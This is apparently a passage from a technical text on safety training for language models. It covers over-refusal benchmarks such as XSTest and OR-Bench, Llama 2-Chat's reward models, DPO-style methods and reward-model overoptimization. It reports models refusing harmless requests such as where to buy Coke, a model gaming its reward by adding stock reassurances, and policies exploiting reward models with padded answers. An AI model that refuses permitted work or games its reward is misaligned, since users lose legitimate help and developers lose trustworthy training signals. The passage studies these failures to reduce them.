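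A red-teaming label of this kind identifies which of two replies to avoid. The label is the same whether the other reply is a thoughtful answer or a bare evasion.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

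Their alternative replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles:

1. A helpful model answers a red-team prompt, writes a critique of its answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites the answer.
2. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
3. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of replies, and a second model picks the better one under a principle.
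4. Researchers train a preference model on these choices together with human helpfulness comparisons, then use it for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues found the final model "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than the earlier kind of model at the same level of helpfulness. However, Bai and colleagues had also changed the judging instructions. Workers had previously been asked only to choose the more harmless reply, but were now told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The comparison model was trained on labels collected before this change, and its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The result therefore combines the effects of AI feedback and a better definition of harmlessness. Human labels collected under the new instructions would have separated the two.

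A model trained too long with the new method also learned a shortcut. It added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-team prompts. Like a stock refusal, the phrase fits almost any such prompt. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by training on less confident labels.

### Llama 2-Chat's two reward models

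Meta's Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, shows how a widely used model combined the two goals. Meta trained a safety reward model, $R_s$, and a helpfulness reward model, $R_h$, each with scores between 0 and 1. *Llama 2* (2023) gives this rule for choosing between them:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

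The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe response. Training converts the chosen score to log-odds, standardizes it and subtracts the KL penalty. There is no multiplier, because only one of the two models scores any given response.

On an untagged prompt, crossing the threshold has a large effect. If a response has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and its safety score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, the log-odds of the score used as its reward drop from 2.2 to −1.8. Above the threshold, extra safety doesn't raise the reward, so the rule doesn't favor refusing.

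On a tagged prompt, helpfulness adds nothing to the reward, so a refusal loses out only if the safety model scores a fuller answer higher. To make that happen, Meta told annotators that a good reply addresses the danger, explains the risks and adds further information where possible. It also made helpfulness data a tenth of the safety model's training mix, which improved the model's accuracy on pairs of safe responses.

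The tags matter because the threshold misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all unsafe responses. Without tags, the helpfulness model would have scored the other 45%.

Meta also measured how safety data affected refusals by training six variants on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, and different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 samples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, but false refusals became more common. This happened both on ordinary prompts and on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts and a much higher share of borderline ones. An average helpfulness score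 is too coarse to reveal refusals as rare as 0.05%, so developers have to test for them directly.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is such a test, written by hand. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten categories. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use figures of speech, and others put violence in a video game or ask about historical events. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, which often differ by only a few words, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process".

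Three of the researchers read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model refuses and then answers anyway. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message:

| Model | Safe prompts, full refusal | Safe prompts, partial refusal | Unsafe prompts, full refusal | Unsafe prompts, partial refusal |
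|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |

Measuring only how often models refuse unsafe prompts can hide differences in how often they refuse safe ones. Llama 2 without its system prompt and GPT-4 fully refused the same share of unsafe prompts, but Llama 2 fully or partly refused 29.6% of safe prompts, compared with 8.4% for GPT-4.

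Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts by nearly two thirds, and the model still did not fully comply with any unsafe prompt. Meta dropped the system prompt after this finding and other criticism. But the unsafe prompts in the test are short and direct, so it cannot show whether the system prompt's extra caution helped against jailbreaks.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words and ignores their context. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that used violent or criminal words in a safe context. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it recognized the game but still refused. A model would learn to refuse based on the word "kill" alone if the word appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training. This explanation fits the refusals,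 but Meta had not published the training data that could confirm it.

### OR-Bench

XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of its safe prompts properly, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench*. They built a larger test automatically with the language model Mixtral. For each of ten categories of harm, Mixtral wrote 2,000 toxic prompts and rewrote each into five that should look dangerous but be safe to answer. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe.

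The benchmark has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. It adds 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Much of the difference between models' safety rates may therefore reflect a general readiness to refuse. Newer models tended to refuse fewer safe prompts than their predecessors. Of the earlier models, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%.

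Some of the "over-refusals" in the hard subset may be correct, because some of its prompts may be toxic. In a check against expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16% of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic, and they put the real starting rate below a tenth. Still, 1.8% of 80,000 would be about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so selecting for refusals could have concentrated these mistakes in the hard subset.

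The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Röttger and colleagues searched responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which counted GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal. This method gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on safe prompts, compared with 8.4% when counted by hand. When GPT-4 was the judge, it missed most partial refusals. Two over-refusal rates are therefore comparable only if researchers counted refusals in the same way.

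### Over-refusal after DPO, IPO and SafeDPO

Few of the papers that introduce constrained methods report over-refusal. Kim and colleagues' XSTest figures for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF are an exception. Cherednichenko and Klypa provide a broader comparison of DPO-style methods, with eight models trained on the same safety data. Averaging their results over the eight models gives:

| Training method | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | Answer quality on AlpacaEval (1–5) |
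|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO reduced successful attacks by nearly 90%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 2% to 32%. Suan, the paper's own method, was safer than IPO, with about as little over-refusal. But it let through more than twice as many attacks as DPO on average, and more on all eight models.

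SafeDPO surprisingly refused less than DPO, even though its loss adds a safety margin. The training data may explain this. Cherednichenko and Klypa appear to have built DPO's pairs from the safety labels, with the safe response preferred. SafeDPO also trains on pairs of two safe responses, with the more helpful one preferred, which gives some incentive to answer. Another possible reason is that SafeDPO's answers were the worst of the five (last column), and a poor or irrelevant answer does not count as a refusal. Over-refusal rates can therefore understate how much helpfulness a model has lost.

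### Changing the score of a refusal

Developers can make refusals less attractive by changing how they are scored. In the Safe RLHF-V project, Ji and colleagues graded safety from −3 for extremely harmful responses to +3 for very safe ones. Basic refusals without guidance get 0 or 1, and higher grades go to responses that warn the user and explain the danger. The instructions for GPT-4o, which judged the trained models, are stricter and give any unexplained refusal 0. The models that supplied responses for the dataset rarely refused concisely, so the researchers had another model write refusals for 4% of the dataset.

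The three-response example shows what such scoring can do. Suppose the refusal's cost is 0 instead of −2. Its combined score is then 0 whatever the multiplier, while the careful answer still scores $1+\lambda$. Raising the multiplier now widens the careful answer's lead. With a budget of zero, the multiplier settles at about 0.90:

| Cost of a refusal | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer |
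|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 24% | 35% | 41% |
| 0 | 9% | 61% | 30% |

The harmful answer becomes less common too, because refusals no longer offset it in the average.

There is little evidence that this remedy works in practice. Ji and colleagues varied the multiplier and the amount of data, but they did not compare training with and without the lower grade for refusals. GPT-4o's evaluation instructions included the same preference, so the win rates cannot show how much the grading helped. They also did not report refusal rates on harmless prompts.

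In OpenAI's rule-based rewards method, published in 2024, developers first decide which requests call for a full answer, which call for a brief refusal with a short apology, and which, such as those involving self-harm, call for a sympathetic reply that declines to give instructions. A language model checks each response against simple statements, such as "the response is judgmental" or "the response refuses", and training adds a weighted sum of the results to the helpfulness reward. An unnecessary refusal breaks a rule and so lowers the reward. OpenAI reported a better balance of safety and usefulness than with its human-feedback baseline.

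The rules also differ on what makes a good refusal. Anthropic wanted its model to engage with a harmful request and explain its objections, and Ji and colleagues give such explanations higher grades. OpenAI's rules for a plain refusal favor brevity and penalize lecturing. Cost models trained under these two standards would rank a brief refusal and one that explains its objections in opposite orders.

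With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI moved to safe-completion training, which scores the model's output instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. If both range from 0 to 1, a harmful answer with a safety score of 0 and a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 both get a reward of 0, while a careful answer with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative can still get some reward. The approach suits dual-use questions, such as those in biology where a general answer is safe but detailed instructions are not. OpenAI reported that it improved safety on such questions and made the model more helpful.

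### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them work out whether an alarming request is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway. In four open models tested on 1,000 harmful prompts, the reasoning rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when it did, the answer tended to become harmful as well.

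Their remedy is to reward harmful reasoning and safe answers at the same time. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the reasoning rises with how harmful a moderation system rates it, up to a cap of 0.3, and the reward for the answer rises with its safety. The idea is that a model that has followed the dangerous reading of a request can better judge whether that reading is right. Training also includes harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness, to keep the model from refusing everything.

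Two simpler versions failed. When Kim and Kumar gave the whole response the sum of both rewards, the answers quickly reached the maximum safety score, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. When they then dropped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, the reasoning became less harmful. Separate rewards for the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens solved both problems.

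They tested the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, against two kinds of jailbreak and on three sets of harmless but alarming prompts, including XSTest. They combined the two rates into one score, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier reasoning model | 0.909 |
| Sum of both rewards for the whole response | 0.910 |
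| SEAR, separate rewards | 0.930 |

The combined score is the quadratic mean of the safety and compliance rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which favors models that do much better on one than the other. A model that refuses everything has 100% safety and 0% compliance and scores 0.71, slightly more than a model with 70% on both. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on each measure or perfect safety with 85% compliance, so the separate rates are more informative.

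SEAR also gave safer answers than the other versions when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. But the method produces harmful reasoning by design, so anyone who deploys such a model has to consider who can read that reasoning.

A more direct remedy within constrained training is to add a second constraint, such as Han's budget for refusing harmless requests, described earlier. That budget depends on an accurate count of refusals.

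### When a refusal is policy

Some refusals that count against a model on these benchmarks may be deliberate. Röttger and colleagues point out that needless refusals make a model less helpful but do not obviously cause harm, so a developer may reasonably accept some of them in return for much better safety. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of XSTest's questions about the private details of fictional characters. OpenAI may have wanted it to be very sensitive about privacy, even if that meant refusing harmless questions. A developer might also train a model to refuse requests for violent plans in fiction, because otherwise adding "in a novel" to a request would work as a jailbreak.

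The benchmarks contain policy choices too. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as one of OR-Bench's voting models but excluded it because its judgments were too conservative and agreed less with those of the other models. A majority vote of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore determines which OR-Bench prompts count as safe or toxic, and another developer could defend a different line. One OR-Bench prompt asks for the steps to create a harmless computer virus for educational purposes. Cherednichenko and Klypa count the refusals of their DPO and SafeDPO models as failures, but a cautious developer might prefer them to Suan's list of steps.

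This defense does not cover most of Llama 2's refusals. No plausible policy forbids saying where to buy a can of Coke. A policy should also produce consistent decisions, but Llama 2 without its system prompt explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft and refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Developers who want to refuse some borderline requests can list them and measure refusals of all other requests separately.

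## Constraints against reward model overoptimization

The constraints so far limit cost but not reward. A reward model only approximates human judgments, however, and training a policy to raise its score too far can make the responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second, proxy reward model on its labels, trained policies against the proxy, and then scored those policies with the gold-standard model.

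In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) define the proxy point as the reward model score beyond which further increases lower true quality. They use constraints to train the policy to reach this score without exceeding it.

A small example shows how such a point arises. Suppose a reward model scores brief answers 0, full answers 1, and answers padded with invented details 3. Their true quality is 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is badly wrong only about padded answers, which the reference model gives once in a thousand times. Lowering $\beta$ in the KL-penalized objective changes the optimal policy as follows:

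| | Brief | Full | Padded | Reward model score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 35% | 64% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.625 | 22% | 73% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| β = 0.5 | 15% | 75% | 10% | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.33 | 4% | 48% | 48% | 1.93 | −0.01 |

At first, training mostly replaces brief answers with full ones, and both columns on the right rise. Beyond the proxy point, at about 0.87, padded answers become common faster than full answers replace brief ones, and the score keeps rising while quality falls.

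### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two scores as rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the original reply, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both replies the same purpose, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise.

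Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other text metrics in place of human judgment. Three measure overlap with the original reply, and three measure the variety and length of the model's output. They chose these metrics so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constraints prevent overoptimization where it would otherwise occur, but not how common it is.

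The proxy points came from training five models on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. This gives one proxy point per reward, but training on one reward also changes the other when the two are correlated.

For example, suppose true quality is highest when two scores both equal 1 and falls with the squared distance from that point. If training on the first score alone raises the second score half as fast, quality peaks when the first score reaches 1.2, because the second score is still improving. By symmetry, when training on the second score alone, quality peaks when that score reaches 1.2. Setting both targets to 1.2 would overshoot the true optimum.

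Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the data from all ten runs, giving the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. They used the surface's highest point, a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, as the joint proxy point. This point differed from the two separate proxy points, and no single run had to pass through it.

The surface was a polynomial of degree 10, restricted to regions with enough data. Each run was normally evaluated 20 times, but the surface kept its general shape with only five evaluations per run. This is a little surprising, because a full polynomial of this degree has 66 coefficients, and ten runs with five evaluations each supply only 50 data points.

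### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

With targets in hand, there are several ways to state the constrained problem. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four of them with ordinary PPO:

| Method | What training optimizes | Condition on each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of scores | None |
| PPO-SAT | Only the condition | Equal to its target |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least its target |
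| All-PPO | Weighted sum of scores | At most its target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Equal to its target |

PPO and All-PPO also keep the KL divergence near a limit by adjusting the KL coefficient in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual roles. The reward scores become constraints, and the policy minimizes its KL divergence from the reference model. The idea comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared KL divergence to a resource that the policy spends to gain reward. Without the targets, the best policy would be the reference model itself.

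The two methods differ once a score passes its target. In μ-PPO, the multiplier on that score can fall to zero, so training stops rewarding increases in the score but does not penalize them. If the scores are correlated, training on the other one can still raise it well beyond its proxy point. ξ-PPO prevents this by letting the multiplier become negative, so that training penalizes the score.

To see the difference, suppose two scores have a normal distribution under the reference model, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The targets are 2 above the reference average for the first score and 1 above it for the second. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the scores and a weight of 1 on the KL term, the averages rise by

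$$w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,w_1 + w_2$$

A weight of 2 on the first score alone meets that score's target and raises the second score by 1.6. This is the μ-PPO solution because both scores are at or above their floors. Meeting both targets exactly requires weights of 3.33 and −1.67, and it increases the KL divergence from the reference model from 2 to 2.5.

PPO-SAT is simpler, since it subtracts a weighted sum of $(r_i-\theta_i)^2$ from the reward, where $\theta_i$ is the target for score $r_i$. Like ordinary PPO, it needs fixed weights. It also has a flaw that Moskovitz and colleagues do not discuss. Their pseudocode penalizes individual scores, but the target is for the average score. A reply's intent score is either 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, a matching reply gets a penalty of 0.27 and a mismatched one gets 0.23, so the penalty is lowest if the intent never matches.

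### Keeping the multipliers in range

Multipliers can lag and oscillate, as in Safe RLHF, and noisy score estimates make this worse. Moskovitz and colleagues limited these problems by passing each multiplier through a bounded function. For μ-PPO and All-PPO they used the logistic function, which gives values between 0 and 1. For ξ-PPO they used tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1 and so allows negative weights.

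If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the bounded multipliers, PPO trains on the combined advantage

$$(2-f_1-f_2)\,\hat A_{\text{KL}} + f_1\,\hat A_1 + f_2\,\hat A_2$$

where $\hat A_{\text{KL}}$ is the advantage for staying near the reference model and the others are for the two scores. When both scores are far below their targets, $f_1$ and $f_2$ approach 1 and the KL term nearly disappears. As the scores reach their targets, its weight returns.

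As a side effect of the bounds, the KL weight is above 1 whenever one multiplier is negative, so the other score always gets less weight than the KL term. Training therefore cannot produce the example's weights of 3.33 and −1.67 unless developers rescale the scores or the KL term.

A bounded multiplier can also get stuck near the end of its range, where the function is almost flat. At an input of 2, tanh is 0.96 and its slope is about a fourteenth of its slope at zero, so the same violation produces a much smaller update. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, made the multipliers "sticky", so they used very little of it. They also measured violations with the rewards the policy received rather than the value network's predictions, because the predictions were inaccurate early in training.

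### Which variants won

Each main experiment used five random seeds and 128,000 training steps. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT with ten runs each, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO continued to raise the intent score above its proxy point, which may account for the gap. ξ-PPO kept both scores close to their targets.

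All-PPO stayed under its ceilings but did worse than the other two constrained methods. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability. Its objective raises the same scores that its constraints hold down, and its multipliers swung widely in the runs they plotted. Even without oscillation, the formulation has another weakness, because all policies with both scores at their ceilings and an acceptable KL divergence have the same weighted sum of scores and so count as equally good. Among these policies, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO still favor the one closest to the reference model.

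They explain the success of the learned multipliers partly by noting that training with fixed weights, even the right ones, doesn't necessarily lead to the constrained solution. That can happen when several policies tie for the best objective value, but not when the objective includes KL divergence. The learned multipliers may have performed better mainly because they found better weights than a search over ten combinations did.

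Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made ξ-PPO worse. With lower targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first but leveled off too low. With higher targets, the KL term did not restrain the policy, which overoptimized the rewards. In the formula for the combined advantage, if the policy cannot reach its targets, both multipliers stay near 1 and the KL weight stays near zero. This may explain the overoptimization, because the higher targets, about 0.25 for METEOR and 0.53 for intent, were near or beyond the top of the range in the earlier runs. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones.

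Fixed weights suit a particular length of training, because the policy passes a proxy point if training continues. Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO degraded less than PPO, although one of its runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. That run's METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score also fell.

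The published replies show that the evaluation score is a poor measure of quality. When a patient complained of a sore throat and headache, a μ-PPO model asked what was wrong with the patient's food and scored 0.67. A PPO-SAT model asked for the patient's name, added "Moth Moth", and scored 0.60. A ξ-PPO model asked a more sensible question about fever and scored 0.70. These scores rank the replies reasonably, but the differences are small for replies of such different quality.

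### Searching for targets during training

Ten preliminary runs would be expensive for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the targets within a single run, using Nelder–Mead search, an old method for finding a maximum without gradients. With two rewards, the search works on a triangle of candidate targets:

1. Train with ξ-PPO toward each pair of targets in the triangle, and record the evaluation score when the policy reaches them.
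2. Reflect the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two, and train toward the new pair.
3. If the new pair is very good, try going farther in the same direction. If it is poor, try a point closer to the midpoint.
4. If that fails too, shrink the triangle toward its best corner and repeat.

The search ran for 256,000 steps, while finding the proxy points with ten runs and then training ξ-PPO takes about 1.4 million steps. The search still produced strong evaluation scores, though it sometimes settled on a local maximum.

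To make the search work, Moskovitz and colleagues started the triangle near the untrained model's scores, because random starting targets were often impossible to reach together. They also stopped pursuing any pair of targets after an eighth of the run and evaluated the policy whether or not it had reached them. They acknowledge that the range of attainable targets was small, so the first triangle had a fair chance of already containing a good pair. The search can also miss good policies because it doesn't evaluate those that training passes through between targets.

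A further test added a third reward, BLEU, which measures word overlap. The search beat PPO with about a third of the total training steps. BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so if that score was unchanged for this test, part of the true objective was also used as a reward.

### The need for the true objective

The main objection to all these methods is that finding a proxy point requires the true objective, which developers lack. If they could measure it easily, they could train on it directly.

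Moskovitz and colleagues concede that their method needs some access, but say that unconstrained methods also need it to choose their weights. They argue that occasional access is enough. Developers could pause training from time to time and ask people, or another AI model, to rate the current policy. In their experiment, finding the surface took about 200 evaluations, far fewer than the number of responses PPO scores during training.

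Developers with that much access could also stop training when the ratings begin to fall. This is a serious alternative for a single reward, but Moskovitz and colleagues point out that when there are several, each stops being useful at a different time, so no single stopping time suits them all. Constraints can hold one score at its target while another continues to rise.

The rewards being optimized are not enough to determine when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may start to decline while the proxy is still improving, so stopping only when the proxy levels off can be too late. It notes that a 2025 method for tuning how hard to optimize at inference time also relies on an independent reward signal.

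### The 2025 re-run with learned reward models

METEOR is a fixed formula and intent is scored by a classifier; neither is a model of human preference. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ξ-PPO in a more realistic setting, as a baseline for their own method, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the proxies' training data and evaluate the results.

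They found the proxy point by running PPO several times without a KL penalty and taking the most conservative value. They also replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1, because their runs had few updates and the multiplier stayed high for too long with tanh after the policy reached its target.

The constraint kept the proxy score near the target, but the gold score continued to change. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that a proxy score alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins. Training was also unstable, and response lengths were more erratic than with any other method they compared.

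The earlier example shows how this can happen. A policy that gives brief answers 71% of the time and padded ones 29% also has an average score of 0.87, the proxy point, but its true quality is −0.29 instead of 0.69. In theory ξ-PPO avoids this policy, because the policy is much farther from the reference model. With one reward model, the ideal solution is the same as that of ordinary KL-penalized training with the right $\beta$, which is 0.625 in the example. A policy still oscillating around its target has no such guarantee, and its responses can change while its average score does not.

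The re-run only partly tests the original method, because it used one reward model and so left out the problem of balancing several. The researchers who tuned it were also proposing a competing method. Still, the re-run is closer than the other experiment to how developers train language models, and it weakens the case for a fixed target.

The competing method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), restricts which responses the policy gives instead of how high they score, on the reasoning that reward models go wrong mainly on unfamiliar text. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy chooses a token to which the reward model gives a very low probability, training assigns the lowest possible value to what follows. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the policy's responses contained only familiar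 tokens, and on 58% when they did not. BSPO achieved the highest gold scores for all three proxy sizes.

In the example, BSPO would rule out padded answers if their wording was rare enough in the training data, and it would then be safe to optimize for a high score. It would not help if the reward model had learned from its training data to score padding highly. Dai, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model.

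### Ceilings in 2026

More recent work still uses ceilings but applies them to different quantities. *IR$^3$* (2026) first splits a reconstructed reward into a clean part and a part that reflects exploitation of the reward model's flaws. One of its four remedies retrains the policy to maximize the clean part while an adaptive Lagrange multiplier keeps the average of the other part below a ceiling. This avoids All-PPO's conflict because the policy no longer maximizes the quantity under the ceiling. The paper describes the ceiling as guaranteed to hold once training converges, but the guarantee covers only exploitation that the split correctly identifies.

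A ceiling can also apply to each response's score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests a cap that replaces any score above $B$ with $B$, in methods that use the reward to steer text generation. In the example, a cap of 1 gives padded and full answers the same score, so optimization does not favor padding. Padding stays rare, and true quality can rise to nearly 1. At the proxy point it is only 0.69, because a limit on the average score allows some responses to score far above that limit.

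The cap also hides real differences between answers, so an excellent answer with a score of 2 would count the same as the full answer. In the paper's experiments, capping reduced exploitation of the reward model but sometimes left responses worse than with no cap. A threshold calculated separately for each prompt did better.

Developers can also improve the reward model so that its score stays useful for longer. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the judgments. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds, but most of the gains came in the first three. Some overoptimization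 remained after the fourth round in every variant. Developers would also have to reset a proxy point after each retraining, as they would a cost budget.

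## Multi-objective preference optimization

Developers who set a cost budget or a target score choose one trade-off before training. But a crime novelist and a school may want different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness from the same assistant. Multi-objective preference optimization postpones the choice by producing either a set of models with different trade-offs or one model that users can adjust. It aims to cover the whole Pareto front.

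### One training run per weighting

The baseline, multi-objective RLHF, applies ordinary RLHF to a weighted sum of scores and repeats the whole run for each weighting. With weight $w$ on helpfulness $r$ and $1-w$ on harmlessness $h$, each run solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[w\,r(x,y)+(1-w)\,h(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the three-response example, harmlessness is the cost with its sign reversed: 2 for the refusal, 1 for the careful answer and −2 for the harmful answer. With $\beta=1$, five evenly spaced weights give these optimal policies:

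| Weight on helpfulness | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 35% | 6% | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 23% | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 27% | 57% | 1.97 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 2.65 | −1.49 |

Because the weights sum to one, equal weights have the same effect as a multiplier of 1 on cost with $\beta$ doubled.

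The main drawback of training a separate model for each weighting of the objectives is the number of reinforcement learning runs. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 runs, three require 66 and four require 286.

### MODPO: a margin from the other objectives

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replace the reinforcement learning with a DPO-style loss. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), starts from the closed-form solution for the weighted sum:

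$$w\,r(x,y)+(1-w)\,h(x,y)=\beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness, and a harmlessness model already exists. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac1w\Big[\beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y)-(1-w)\,h(x,y)\Big]+\frac{\beta}{w}\log Z(x)$$

As in ordinary DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. This leaves the following loss, with $y_+$ for the response that the judge found more helpful:

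$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac1w\Big[\beta\big(\rho_\pi(x,y_+)-\rho_\pi(x,y_-)\big)-(1-w)\big(h(x,y_+)-h(x,y_-)\big)\Big]\right)$$

The harmlessness difference acts as a margin. With more objectives, the margin is a weighted sum of the differences in all the other scores.

Helpfulness judges prefer the harmful answer to the careful one 88% of the time, but its harmlessness score is 3 lower. With equal weights and $\beta=1$, when a judge prefers the harmful answer, the expression inside $\sigma$ before training is $(0+1.5)/0.5=3$ and the loss is 0.05. When a judge prefers the careful answer, the expression is −3 and the loss is 3.05. Each of these rarer judgments therefore has about 20 times as much influence on the gradient, which more than offsets their lower frequency. Training settles when the harmful answer is 0.61 times as likely as the careful one, which matches the 23% and 38% in the table.

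As with SafeDPO's margin when the labels are not swapped, this result depends on having some judgments in favor of the careful answer.

The MODPO loss is identical to the loss in SACPO's second run if a DPO-trained helpfulness model supplies the margin, the comparisons are about safety, and the weights are 1 and $\lambda$.

A simpler method trains on both sets of comparisons at once and weights the two DPO losses. Even with perfect data, this gives a different result, because it averages the judges' probabilities instead of the scores. Harmlessness judges prefer the harmful answer about 5% of the time, so the average probability of preferring it is 46%. The harmful answer ends up 0.87 times as likely as the careful one, instead of the 0.61 times that averaging the scores would give.

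### MODPO against the baseline

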